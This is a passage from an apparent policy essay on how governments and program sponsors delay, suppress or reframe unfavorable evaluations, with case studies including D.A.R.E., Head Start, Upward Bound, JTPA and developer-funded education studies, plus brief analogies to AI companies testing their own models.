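White House spokesman Raj Shah publicly defended the administration by saying that the leak came from "someone with an ideological agenda", according to Artsakhpress' *Trump administration does not approve report on refugees*. Even if that were true, it would not show whether the numbers were wrong.

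Better defenses were available. The Center for Public Integrity's *Data defies Trump claims that refugees and asylees are a taxpayer burden* confirms that the president had asked about costs, so a report on costs did answer the order. Nobody seems to have planned to publish the draft either, as Snopes points out. Officials could also fairly have argued about the method, since one decision about whom to count changed the result by $46 billion. But an official worried about the method would have asked for both totals. Because the final report left out taxes altogether, its readers could not work out either total.

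This is the strongest case of suppression among the six, because officials had the calculation and removed half of it. In the other five, officials could say they were waiting for better analysis.

In February 2024, under President Joe Biden, the same department published a successor study. HHS (2024) announced a net gain of nearly $124 billion from refugees and people granted asylum between 2005 and 2019, and called the work "groundbreaking". Biden had raised the limit on refugee admissions, so the result now suited the administration. The department's staff had reached much the same conclusion both times, but it was treated differently because a different president was in office.

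### Upward Bound, the disputed case

Upward Bound is a federal program that prepares disadvantaged high school students for college. From 1992 to 1994, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned about 1,500 applicants to the program and about 1,300 to a control group, at 67 projects run by colleges. *The Impacts of Regular Upward Bound on Postsecondary Outcomes* (Seftor, Mamun and Schirm 2009) follows the students until seven to nine years after they were due to finish high school. Students assigned to the program took more math in high school and were more likely to earn a vocational certificate. The evaluators detected no increase in overall college enrollment or in bachelor's degrees.

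The argument is about how to combine results from the 67 sampled projects. Some represented many more projects than others, so the evaluators weighted students differently to make the results describe the whole national program. This gave one project roughly a quarter of the total weight.

A hypothetical example shows how much that can matter. Suppose the program raises college graduation by 6 percentage points at 66 projects and appears to lower it by 10 points at the remaining one. If every project counts equally, the average gain is nearly 6 points. If that one project counts for a quarter of the average, the gain is 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10, or 2 points. An effect that small could easily fall within the margin of error, which the unequal weights also widen.

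The criticism comes mainly from the Pell Institute, the research arm of an association that represents Upward Bound and similar programs. Its *Addressing Study Error in the National Evaluation of Upward Bound* argues that sampling flaws and other errors confounded some of the study's major conclusions. The critics say that one project was given too much weight, that it poorly represented the colleges it stood for, and that its control students were stronger than its program students from the start. Such an imbalance can easily arise even in an honest lottery, because random assignment balances large groups well but can leave large differences between groups at a project with only a few dozen students. The weighting then magnifies those differences. The Pell Institute's *Setting the Record Straight* concludes that the trial actually shows strong positive impacts.

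The evaluators answer that they drew a nationally representative sample because the government wanted to know about the national program. Mathematica's *Upward Bound* describes the design in those terms. A project has a large weight because it represents many others, and dropping it leaves those others unrepresented in the estimate. Dropping a project after seeing that it lowers the result is also risky in general, because an analyst who keeps looking through 67 projects can usually find one whose removal improves the result.

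The weighted estimate measures the right quantity but depends heavily on one place, while the critics' estimate is steadier but describes something narrower than the national program. A careful reader would probably want to see both, and would be less sure than either side that the question is settled.

The department held the report for more than a year. According to a White House list of planned program improvements, the department had done additional analyses and planned to have independent experts review them in the summer of 2008. In January 2009, in the last week of George W. Bush's presidency, departing political appointees ordered the report's release. The Pell Institute reports that they did so despite objections from the career staff who had monitored the contract and a formal review rating of "disapproval to publish".

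In this case, the politicians wanted to release the unfavorable result and the technical staff wanted to withhold it. The staff could be seen as experts resisting pressure to publish bad research or as officials protecting a program they liked, and both could be true of the same person. They may have sincerely believed in the sampling objection but also noticed it sooner because the result was disappointing.

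A valid objection therefore doesn't prove that a delay was legitimate. A serious flaw justifies time for checking, but the checking can also go on until everyone has lost interest, and for the first year outsiders can't tell which is happening. The department could have set an end date for the review and then published the report with the staff's dissent attached, so that readers had both the estimate and the reasons to doubt it. Publication did at least let the argument continue in the open. Harris, Nathan and Marksteiner (2014) returned to the same trial in *The Upward Bound College Access Program 50 Years Later*, and thanked both Seftor and the department's former project officer for their comments.

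### Who held the reports and what got them out

| Evaluation | When the sponsor had results | When the public saw them | What brought them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled Families | Late summer 2015 (interim) | August 2016 in part, October 2016 in full | A leak, then an inquiry by MPs |
| Sex offender program | February 2012 (earlier research) | June 2017 | The ministry's own release, after press coverage |
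| Anti-drug campaign | 2005 at the latest | August 2006 at the latest | An audit that senators ordered |
| Head Start | October 2012 (date on the report) | December 2012 | Release of a study that Congress had required |
| Refugee draft | July 2017 | September 2017 | A leak |
| Upward Bound | More than a year before release | January 2009 | An order from departing appointees |

In every case, a government body with a stake in the program controlled the official release. The researchers on Troubled Families, the anti-drug campaign and Upward Bound all worked for independent organizations, but ministers or officials still decided when to release the finished reports. Dawes told the MPs that ministers were not involved in the content but did choose the publication date.

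In several cases the result came out because someone outside the sponsor's control could demand it or already had a copy. Legislators can demand a report only if they know it exists, which the MPs learned from the leak. Leaks depend on an insider who will take the risk and a reporter who thinks the story is worth telling. Casey's argument that suppression would be pointless is therefore most convincing for a program the prime minister had staked his reputation on. It would be much safer to suppress a null result on a small training scheme in one county.

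Cases like these can't show how common suppression is, because we know only about the ones where suppression failed. Suppose one government suppresses 100 unwelcome reports and three of them leak, while another suppresses only three and all of them leak. A historian would find three scandals in each country. After the Troubled Families affair, the BBC's policy editor, Chris Cook, wrote that the British government suppresses unhelpful research "all the time". He may well be right, but the cases that reached the newspapers aren't enough to establish it.

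Case histories also lack a control group. Fourteen months between interim results and publication looks bad, but it would mean less if British departments took just as long to publish favorable evaluations. Those delays would be harder to spot, because people don't leak favorable reports to *Newsnight* for being late. To find out whether unfavorable evaluations really take longer to publish, researchers have to start from a list of all the evaluations that a government commissioned and trace what happened to each one.

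## Case histories of evaluations that were published and then discounted or reframed

A sponsor that can't keep a result from the public can still argue about what it means. Evaluations of four well-known American programs were published, and both supporters and opponents of the programs made the results count for less, or more, than the evidence justified.

### D.A.R.E.

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983. Once a week for 17 weeks, a uniformed police officer taught a fifth- or sixth-grade class about drugs and how to turn them down. Parents, teachers and police chiefs liked the program, Congress funded it, and by 1994 just over half of US school districts were using it.

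In 1991 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, hired the Research Triangle Institute to review the evidence on D.A.R.E. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), D.A.R.E. told its state coordinators that the study would "give us ammunition to respond to critics". The researchers surveyed school districts and pooled the results of eight earlier evaluations in a meta-analysis.

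*A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994) pooled the results of eight evaluations. Because these measured drug use in different ways, the researchers converted each result into an effect size, the difference between the D.A.R.E. pupils and the comparison group divided by the standard deviation. The effect sizes for drug use ranged from 0 to 0.11, with a weighted average of 0.06. If drug use followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.06 would mean that the average D.A.R.E. pupil did better than about 52% of pupils without the program, compared with 50% if the program had no effect. Programs with more discussion and practice had substantially larger effects.

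D.A.R.E. stopped supporting the study after the researchers presented preliminary results in 1993. It lobbied the institute to quash the report and tried to get the *American Journal of Public Health* to postpone the article. *Drug Prevention Placebo*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the journal's director of publication as saying that D.A.R.E. "tried to intimidate us". The journal published the article anyway. *Study Critical of Anti-Drug Program Called Flawed* (Miller, 1994) reports that the journal's editor, Mervyn Susser, said the article had received four entirely positive reviews.

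The National Institute of Justice decided not to publish the full report and sent out a two-page summary instead. The researchers had submitted a longer summary, Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues (1994), *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E.® Program*, so the two can be compared. The researchers concluded that D.A.R.E.'s original curriculum had been "less successful than interactive programs" at preventing drug use, and that the interactive programs did significantly better on every outcome except knowledge about drugs. The institute's version suggested instead that D.A.R.E. "may benefit from using more interactive strategies". It opened with the program's popularity and didn't get to drug use until the second page.

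I wouldn't call this suppression, because the institute did report that the effects on drug use were small, readers could order the full report by phone, and the researchers also put popularity first in their own summary. But a school principal who read only the institute's version wouldn't have learned that other programs had done measurably better, which is what someone choosing a program most needs to know.

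An institute spokeswoman defended the decision, telling Miller that the samples were too small and the comparison programs too different from D.A.R.E. The second point has some merit, since Ringwalt and colleagues acknowledged that the other programs may have run under closer supervision. Susan Ennett replied that the institute had commented on drafts throughout and that outsiders had reviewed the project four times. The institute also told readers to be careful with the drug-use findings but gave no such warning about the popularity findings, which came from asking district drug-prevention coordinators how much other people liked the program.

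D.A.R.E.'s spokeswoman replied that the researchers had studied an outdated curriculum and that the children were too young to be using drugs. The point about age was reasonable, because a program can't prevent much drug use among 11-year-olds if hardly any of them use drugs, but in that case benefits should have appeared as the children grew up. The criminologist Dennis Rosenbaum followed 1,798 pupils over six years and found that the program's benefits wore off within a year or two. Among suburban pupils, D.A.R.E. was associated with drug use that was 3 to 5 percentage points higher. Meanwhile, D.A.R.E.'s website quoted Rosenbaum's work as evidence of "some beneficial effects" but left out the rest of the sentence, which said that the effects had dissipated.

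Many districts kept the program. To find out why, Carol Weiss, Erin Murphy-Graham and Sarah Birkeland studied 16 districts in four states where large evaluations of D.A.R.E. had taken place. They published their results in 2005, and *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice* (Berman and Fox, 2009) describes the study in detail. The federal bureau that gave D.A.R.E. its first national grant paid for that account, which is fairly sympathetic to the districts. Nearly all the local officials knew about the research, though Weiss had expected that they wouldn't. They had heard about it mostly from the news, and some had kept the clippings. Six districts had dropped D.A.R.E. within the previous few years, each partly because of the research.

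Officials who kept D.A.R.E. often had sensible reasons, though Weiss described their thinking as a mixture of "rationality and rationalization". One school board member thought it was "silly" to expect D.A.R.E. alone to reduce drug use. Others valued the contact between children and police officers. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, for instance, D.A.R.E. officers at a nearby school helped reassure students that it was safe to come back. Officials also commonly made the weaker argument that their local version of D.A.R.E. was better than the ones in the studies, which could be true in some districts but not in most.

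Funding rules then forced many districts to respond, which Weiss's team called "imposed use." From July 1998, the federal government expected districts to spend their drug-prevention grants on programs with evidence of effectiveness, and it left D.A.R.E. off a preliminary list of such programs. In 2002 Congress wrote the list into law over D.A.R.E.'s objections. The law didn't forbid districts to use D.A.R.E., but many officials thought it did. *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from a lecture by Weiss, reports that about eight years after the first evaluation evidence came in, more districts were leaving D.A.R.E. than joining it. Weiss thought the gradual spread of the research and a fading sense of crisis about teenage drug use had also contributed.

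*The Fairy Godmother—and Her Warts* (Weiss, Murphy‐Graham et al., 2008) counts the reduced support for D.A.R.E. as an advantage of the federal requirement. It's less clear that the programs on the list belonged there. Berman and Fox quote the researcher Dennis Gorman, who suspected that many of them differed from D.A.R.E. mainly in how their evaluators had analyzed and reported the data.

D.A.R.E. eventually changed. Under pressure from Congress, the Justice Department brought the program's leaders and critics together in a Washington hotel in May 1998. The department didn't consider dropping D.A.R.E., because it had the country's largest network for delivering drug education and officials wanted to use that network to teach better lessons. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation then paid $13.7 million for a new curriculum and a large trial. Hurricane Katrina displaced some of the pupils in the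 trial, and many in the control group were getting other drug education. Zili Sloboda's team published the final results in 2009, which showed that pupils who had taken the new lessons were more likely to drink and smoke than the control group.

D.A.R.E. switched to another curriculum, called *keepin' it REAL*, and commissioned an evaluation of the elementary school version. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*, report less drinking and vaping than they would have expected without the program. They compared each pupil with a computer-generated one, whose behavior they predicted from surveys in 25 earlier studies, because they had no real control group. They had usable one-year data for only 24% of the 6,122 pupils who started. The study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, when children probably had fewer chances to drink with friends. The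 simulated pupils didn't reflect this, as real control pupils would have, so the apparent benefit may come from the lockdowns rather than the program.

Police officers still teach D.A.R.E. to more than 1.2 million American pupils. The National Institute of Justice, which once played down the findings about the original D.A.R.E. program, now rates that program "Ineffective" on its CrimeSolutions website.

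### Head Start and the Westinghouse study

Head Start's defenders had much stronger complaints about method in 1969 than D.A.R.E., whose complaints were mostly weak. Head Start was four years old and enormously popular. Its planners had intended a pilot, but demand raised the first year's budget from $17 million to $103 million. In 1968 the federal antipoverty agency hired the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University to find out whether the gains lasted. The researchers tested nearly 2,000 children in the first three grades, only some of whom had attended Head Start. They found no lasting gains from summer courses and only modest ones from full-year courses.

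President Richard Nixon used findings from a study of Head Start before the researchers had finished their report. In a message to Congress on February 19, 1969, he said that the program's long-term effect "appears to be extremely weak". Critics had to respond to this one-sentence summary because they couldn't yet read the study. *The Politics of Evaluation* (Williams and Evans, 1969) describes the uproar that followed in Congress, the executive branch and universities. John Evans ran evaluation at the agency that had commissioned the study, and he defended it.

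The main objection was to the comparison group. The researchers had no test scores from before preschool, so they matched children on their families' social and economic position. Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher argued in 1970 that such matching tends to make a program for poor children look harmful.

1. Suppose a perfect index of home advantages would give Head Start families an average of 90 and other local families an average of 100.
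2. The researchers have only a rough index. Within each group, 80% of the variation in its scores is real and the rest is error.
3. They compare a Head Start family and another family that both score 95.
4. The Head Start family has scored 5 points above its group's average, and part of that is probably luck. The best guess at its true level is 90 + 0.8 × 5, or 94.
5. The other family has scored 5 points below its group's average, so the best guess at its true level is 100 − 0.8 × 5, or 96.

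The two families have the same index score, but their true home advantages differ by 2 points on average. If children's later test scores follow home advantages point for point, a preschool with no effect will appear to lower scores by 2 points. In general, the bias is the true gap between the groups multiplied by the share of the index that is error. The bias disappears if staff choose children using the same rough index that the researchers use, but Head Start did not choose its pupils that way. Under that method, families with equal scores would have had no hidden difference.

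Head Start's own director of evaluation at the time recalled years later, on the American Evaluation Association's blog AEA365, trying to make the study as good as possible "despite grievous flaws". The method therefore deserved criticism, but how much the flaws mattered is less clear. Barnow (1973), in *Evaluating Project Head Start*, reanalyzed the same data with a different statistical model and found gains in thinking skills for minority children and for white children from families headed by mothers. The agency had originally asked whether gains were permanent, and there was no evidence that these were.

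Head Start survived and gradually replaced its summer courses with full-year ones, in line with the study's findings. The argument about lasting effects restarted when the government ran a randomized trial, whose delayed third-grade results were among the contested cases described above. Assigning children by lottery avoids the matching problem, so the program's critics had stronger evidence this time. Lips and Muhlhausen (2010), in *Head Start Earns an F*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited the trial's first-grade results and urged Congress to reconsider spending more than $9 billion a year.

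The National Head Start Association, the program's trade association, responded in *The Head Start Advantage* (2017) that many children in the control group had attended other good preschools, and that this hid some of Head Start's benefit. It also pointed to gains among subgroups, such as Spanish-speaking children, and to changes in parents' behavior, such as more time spent reading.

The point about other preschools is valid, but it can't do as much work as the association wants. Suppose Head Start raises scores by 6 points compared with staying at home, and 40% of the control group attend a preschool that is just as good. The trial will show a gain of 0.6 × 6, or 3.6 points. Analysts can undo this by dividing the measured gain by 0.6, but if the measured gain has faded to nothing by third grade, dividing it by 0.6 still gives nothing. (The margin of error grows too, so a modest lasting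 gain remains possible.)

### The negative income tax experiments

In the next case, the sponsor rushed to publish. Under a negative income tax, the government guarantees every family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. If the guarantee is $4,000 and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family earning $3,000 gets $2,500. The worry is that people will work less, so the federal government tested this in four randomized experiments starting in 1968. The first covered about 1,300 families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania.

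Nixon proposed a similar plan for families with children in August 1969. In February 1970, while a House committee was considering it, the antipoverty agency released early results from New Jersey. The agency said the results gave no sign that people were working less, but they covered only some of the families, and many of those had less than a year of data. The House passed the plan that April. Congress's auditors criticized the release as premature, and the plan died in the Senate.

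When the researchers finished their analysis a few years later, they found that husbands had reduced their working hours by a few percent and wives by considerably more. The early claim was about right for husbands but wrong for wives. Officials had a decent reason to release the data early, since Congress was about to vote and better evidence wouldn't arrive in time. But they probably wouldn't have rushed to release equally thin data showing that people had quit their jobs.

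The largest experiment, in Seattle and Denver, enrolled nearly 5,000 families. Its researchers reported in the late 1970s that marriages among black and white couples broke up roughly 40% to 60% faster with the payments than without them. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped design Nixon's plan, held hearings on the results in 1978 and publicly changed his mind about guaranteed incomes. The experiments were mainly meant to study how the payments affected work effort, but divorce now dominated the debate.

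Oddly, the least generous payments seemed to break up the most marriages. In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data. Many families in Seattle and Denver had also received job counseling or subsidized training, and Cain and Wissoker argued that the original analysis hadn't properly separated the effects of these services from those of the payments. When they separated them, they found no significant effect of the payments on marriage. Two of the original researchers, Michael Hannan and Nancy Tuma, defended their analysis in the same journal. I don't think outsiders can be confident about who was right, but by then it made little difference to policy, because the original finding had been public for more than a decade and Congress had long since turned to other matters.

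### The National JTPA Study

The fourth case shows why people who run programs may fear an honest evaluation. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid local agencies to train poor adults and young people who had left school. In 1986 the Labor Department commissioned a randomized trial. Researchers asked more than 200 local agencies to host it, and only 16 took part.

The agencies that declined mostly said they objected to turning away eligible people by lottery or worried about how it would look. These concerns were serious, since staff would have had to recruit extra applicants and then tell a third of them to stay away for 18 months. Few agencies said they were afraid of the results, but most that were afraid would not have admitted it. The low turnout also weakened the study, since agencies that volunteer for a trial may be better run than those that refuse.

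About 20,000 people applied at the 16 sites and entered the lottery. Over the next 30 months, women assigned to the program earned about $1,200 more than women in the control group, and men $1,000 more. Young people had no detectable gain in earnings, and in the first 18 months, young men in the program earned less than those in the control group.

In 1995 Congress cut the youth program's budget by about 80%. A new Republican majority was looking for savings and might have cut it anyway, but the study made the decision easy to defend. The adult program, which had raised earnings, received no comparable increase. If that pattern is typical, program managers are right to be nervous about evaluations, because a bad result can hurt a program much more than a good one can help it.

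Congress cut youth funding at agencies across the country, including those that had declined to host the trial. The trial showed that this program hadn't helped young people, but it didn't show that training can't. Campbell's experimental administrators would have had a second approach ready to try with the same money. Instead, Congress cut most of the money, and people running other youth programs could see what had happened to one that submitted to a fair test. D.A.R.E., by contrast, had attacked its evaluators and kept its federal support for years.

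### Five ways to weaken a finding

The same few arguments recur in these cases. Each is sometimes right, so it is useful to ask what would make it right in a particular case.

*Attacking the method* is fair when critics can say which way a flaw biases the result and roughly how much, as Campbell and Erlebacher did for the Westinghouse study. The National Institute of Justice objected that a sample was small, but a small sample only makes the estimate uncertain, and the true effect could as easily be worse than the estimate as better. Critics should also be willing to say what kind of study they would accept.

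*The claim that the program has since changed* is nearly always true, because a good evaluation takes years and programs change in the meantime. If that were enough to dismiss a result, almost no evaluation could count against a program. The argument is stronger when the change addresses the reason for the failure and the sponsor sets a date for a new test. Richard Clayton, one of the researchers on the D.A.R.E. report, told Reason magazine that the 1994 curriculum was only "slightly changed". Until new results arrive, the old ones are usually the best guide available. AI developers release new versions every few months, so they will be able to use this argument constantly. But they have less excuse for it, because repeating a test on a new model may take days, whereas repeating the D.A.R.E. trial took most of a decade.

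People who *switch the outcome* abandon a program's original goal and defend it for another benefit. Local officials who defended D.A.R.E. this way were entitled to care about relations between police and children, and the evaluators noted that nobody had studied the relationships between officers and pupils. But Berman and Fox quote Rosenbaum's reply that D.A.R.E. was "marketed and sold exclusively for its drug prevention benefits". The new benefit also needs evidence as good as the evidence against the old one. Rosenbaum had measured attitudes toward the police, and the improvement wore off, as did the program's other effects. Opponents can switch outcomes too, as they did when the debate over guaranteed incomes moved from work to divorce. That was legitimate, since a policy that breaks up families does serious harm whether or not anyone set out to measure it, but the finding needed more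 checking than it got before politicians relied on it.

*Citing satisfaction* is poor evidence that a program works. High ratings do suggest that schools will keep offering a program and that pupils will put up with it, which matters when two programs work equally well. But most children didn't become drug users whether or not they took D.A.R.E., and a grateful parent sees only the children who took it. An AI company makes the same mistake if it answers a worrying safety test by citing its customers' approval, because customers don't see attacks that haven't happened yet.

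*Picking a subgroup* is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a program has no effect on anyone, and an analyst checks 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A subgroup result is much more convincing if the evaluators named the group in advance, as they did with young people in the JTPA study, or if it shows up again in new data. The gains Barnow found for particular groups of Head Start children needed that confirmation. So did the increase in drug use among suburban D.A.R.E. pupils, which got most of the press attention, although for pupils as a whole the study found only that the benefits had worn off.

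## How often findings go missing and evaluators come under pressure

Nobody knows what share of government evaluations goes missing, mainly because few governments have kept a full list of what they commissioned. Auditors and researchers have instead measured more visible signs, such as how long an agency held back its reports, or how much better results are when a program's maker pays for the study. They have also asked evaluators whether sponsors pressure them. This evidence is informative, but it is likely to miss the findings that sponsors hid most successfully.

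### Finished reports that waited for years

The Employment and Training Administration, part of the US Labor Department, pays for job training and for research on whether it works. In 2008 it released 34 research reports. According to GAO's *Employment and Training Administration* (2010), 20 of them had waited between two and five years for approval. Those 20 had cost about $28 million, and most evaluated ways to train workers or help them find jobs.

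Agency officials blamed the delays on inadequate methods and poor writing. The auditors replied that the agency had agreed to the methods when it designed the studies and had approved earlier drafts. A well-designed study can still go wrong, for example if evaluators lose track of too many participants, but that is unlikely to explain 20 late reports. It can't explain the delay to one of them, a research methods paper on how to use experiments to evaluate job training.

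The dates suggest that reports got stuck rather than moving slowly. The other 14 came out within a year, four of them within two weeks, and none of the 34 took between one and two years. The agency's head of research couldn't publish anything without approval from the assistant secretary's office. Officials also had no system for tracking finished reports, so they couldn't easily tell which were late or where they were.

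The 59% figure likely overstates how much of its research the agency delayed. Eight of the late reports arrived on the same day in April 2005 and came out on the same day in September 2008, so officials probably made one decision about all eight. If reports that arrived on the same day count as one, the late share falls to 46% (11 of 24).

The agency also seems to have been clearing a backlog, since it released 17 of the 20 late reports within five weeks. Suppose an agency finishes 20 reports a year, publishes 16 promptly and holds back four. If it then releases five years' worth of held reports at once, 20 of that year's 36 releases (56%) will be late, although the agency delayed only 20% of its reports. But GAO's count leaves out any reports still waiting for release at the end of 2008.

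GAO didn't separate favorable reports from unfavorable ones, so its count can't show how much of the delay was suppression. One of the late reports, which estimated the effects of the agency's main training programs, had broadly favorable results and still went unreleased for nearly three years. Congress had also ordered an impact evaluation of those programs by 2005, but the agency didn't hire anyone to do it until 2008. That delay isn't counted among the 20 because no report had been written yet.

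### Departments that couldn't list their own research

In Britain, *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016) tried to start from what the government had commissioned. Stephen Sedley is a retired appeal judge and was a trustee of Sense about Science, the charity that set up the inquiry. His team sent freedom of information requests to 24 government departments and two agencies, asking for every study commissioned between July 2013 and July 2015 and the number that remained unpublished.

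| Department's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Supplied a full list | 4 |
| Pointed to a public database of everything it had commissioned | 3 |
| Pointed to a public list or database, without confirming that it covered everything | 3 |
| Said a list would cost too much to compile | 7 |
| Said it didn't hold the information | 4 |
| Had commissioned no research | 3 |

Only seven departments and both agencies could produce a roughly complete record. Some of the other departments probably had little to record, since the four that held no information included the two offices that manage the government's business in Parliament. But the seven that cited cost included the Treasury and the Home Office. Two more cited cost for not checking whether their public lists were complete, which makes nine, although Sedley's text says ten.

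The law lets departments refuse a request that would cost more than about £600 to answer, or roughly three days of one official's time. Some requests would have taken far longer. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, which has around 1,000 studies running in a typical year, said its search could take up to 160 working days.

Sedley found good evidence of delays but "no recent evidence of the indefinite suppression of research", and thought most outside studies were probably published without undue delay. A minister, Lord Young, repeated the finding on suppression to the House of Lords a year later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government-commissioned Research Debate* (2017). That finding is less reassuring than it sounds because Sedley had no complete lists of studies and relied largely on cases the press had already reported.

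In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Rutter takes the inquiry as evidence of disorganization, as most people who have worked in government probably would. But disorganization makes suppression easier. Sedley describes "ghost research", which only the officials who commissioned it know about. Once they change jobs, a report can disappear without anyone deciding to hide it, and an official who does want to hide one has a ready excuse. Outsiders think such a study is unlikely to exist, so in Dye's model they learn almost nothing from silence.

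Good records don't guarantee publication, though. The department behind the delayed Troubled Families evaluation was one of the four that supplied a full list.

Officials also delay reports for reasons that have little to do with whether a program worked. The head of the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists cover science, told Sedley about "the Grid", the prime minister's office's schedule of government announcements. Advisers delayed a 200-page report on mental health, she said, because two pages on recession and depression clashed with a speech about the economy. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired a parliamentary science committee, argued that if a finding affects public safety, releasing it before the government has a response could damage confidence. Sedley accepted an exception for danger to the public but thought departments should explain any delay.

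### Why developers' own studies look better

A sponsor can also keep bad results from reaching a government archive. The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse is an archive of vetted studies that helps schools decide what to buy. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared independent studies in this archive with studies run or funded by the developer, meaning the person or company that made the program under test, such as a reading course. For the same program, the developer's studies found effects 1.7 times as large.

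The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* gives more detail on an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones on reading and math, going back to 1984. Wolf counted a study as the developer's even if the company had hired an outside researcher to do it. She accounted for differences in sample size, pupils' ages and the type of program, since one-to-one tutoring, for example, tends to produce larger gains than a whole-class curriculum.

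Developer studies might show better results simply because the programs are better, since in Pritchett's model advocates with very effective programs are the keenest to test them. Wolf and colleagues could test this explanation because 18 programs had studies of both kinds. The gap remained when they compared studies of the same program. That rules out better programs as the whole explanation, although the sample is small.

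Another possible cause is that developers publish only their good results. Suppose a program raises test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and five small trials produce estimates of −0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, which average to the true effect. If the developer calls the two worst trials "pilots" and doesn't publish them, each published result is still accurate, but their average is 0.17, about 1.7 times the true effect.

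Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results more often than independent researchers do. They point out that a government or foundation usually pays for an independent study and expects a report whatever the results. A company can decide not to release its study, or can publish it without the outcomes that didn't improve.

Developers can also decide whose results count. The Hechinger Report relates an anecdote about a reading study in which researchers dropped struggling pupils from the program group if they hadn't finished the course, but kept weak readers in the control group. This is a cruder version of the comparison between finishers and dropouts that Campbell jokingly recommended. Wolf found one developer study in which some pupils were removed from the program group after a lottery had assigned them to it.

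The choice of test probably matters more, and it can be entirely honest. The educational researchers Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of reading, math and science programs, as Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarizes. Effects were about twice as large on tests that the experimenters had made as on independent ones. Effects were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. (Slavin had co-created a widely used reading program himself, so he knew the problem from both sides.)

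For example, if a vocabulary course teaches 50 unusual words and the test covers those 50, pupils who took the course will do much better than pupils who never saw the words. The developer can fairly say that a general reading test would miss most of what the course taught, but a school that wants better readers needs the general test results. Careful evaluators would report both results and state which one they had chosen as the main outcome before they started.

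### Closer delivery or biased analysis?

A more flattering explanation is that developers deliver their programs better. They train the teachers, answer questions and notice when a class has skipped a unit. Criminologists have argued about this for two decades. In 2005 Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan pooled 300 randomized trials of programs meant to reduce crime by working with individuals. Reported effects were consistently and substantially larger when the evaluators had a lot of influence over how staff delivered the program. Petrosino and Soydan also reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses. Only 12 had tested for this pattern, and 11 of those had found it.

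They called the two main explanations "high fidelity", meaning better delivery, and "cynical", meaning bias in favor of the program. Their data can't show which is right, because nobody assigned evaluators to programs at random. Wolf's comparison doesn't show it either, because two studies of the same reading course may differ both in who analyzed the scores and in how much help the teachers got.

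People who design programs tend to prefer the delivery explanation. Kumpfer, Scheier and Brown (2018) describe family programs that did well in tightly controlled trials but failed to repeat their results when independent agencies delivered them under looser conditions. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, a 2021 review, found larger reductions in bullying when a program's developer took part in the evaluation. The review mentions biased judgment and better delivery as possible reasons, and adds that teachers may be more motivated when the developer is around.

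Even if better delivery explains the whole gap, most buyers should give more weight to the independent result. A school that buys the course will get a manual and perhaps a day of training, but no developer staff on site. The developer's study estimates what the program can do with expert support, which is useful to know but may not be what the school is buying.

The gap is clearer in some fields than in others. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, a 2025 review, compared results from 52 trials and found the smallest effects when evaluators had played no part in designing or delivering the program. But that average effect was uncertain, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* describes a similar result for parenting programs, where studies with a likely conflict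 of interest reported larger effects, but not significantly so. The direction of the gap is fairly consistent across fields, but its size is much less certain, so the evidence doesn't justify cutting every developer's result by a fixed 40%.

Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, object that most of this research looks for bias in only one direction. Independent evaluators may enjoy exposing a popular program, or expect a negative result to attract more attention. They may also lean toward good news if they want more work from the agency that hired them. Sherman and Strang's main example of hostile bias is a Kansas City police experiment whose results came out in 1974. Robbery differed substantially between areas with more and fewer patrols, but with only 15 areas the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers reported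 no effect, which misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial in 110 high-crime places found that patrols did help. The researchers' conclusion could just as easily have come from a statistical mistake as from hostility, since people often read "not significant" as "no effect".

They also describe 12 trials of restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. The eight trials with independent analysts found more benefit than the four that the developers analyzed. But independence was hard to define. Sherman and Strang had developed seven of the eight, and the British government hired Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University to evaluate them. When the government asked for comments on Shapland's draft, Sherman suggested measuring how often people reoffended as well as whether they did. Shapland added the analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across the seven trials.

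That may well have been good advice, since a program that cuts a burglar's offenses from ten to three has achieved something. But the most favorable result in an independent evaluation came from an analysis that the developer proposed after seeing a draft. Sherman and Strang disclose this themselves and note that almost none of these details had appeared in published reports, so a reviewer sorting studies into "developer" and "independent" would have had no way to know about the developer's involvement.

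The delivery argument has the opposite implication in AI testing. A company's own staff should be better than outsiders at getting a model to show what it can do, so if they are honest and thorough, their tests for dangerous abilities should find more danger than outside tests of the same model. If they find less, better delivery can't explain the difference.

### What a complete set of trials looks like

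The best way to measure missing results is to get the records of every trial, published or not. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this for two US "nudge units", teams that test small changes to government letters, forms and reminders to encourage actions such as claiming a benefit. One unit was part of the federal government, and the other was an outside organization that mostly advised cities. Both gave the researchers records of their trials, including those never written up for a journal.

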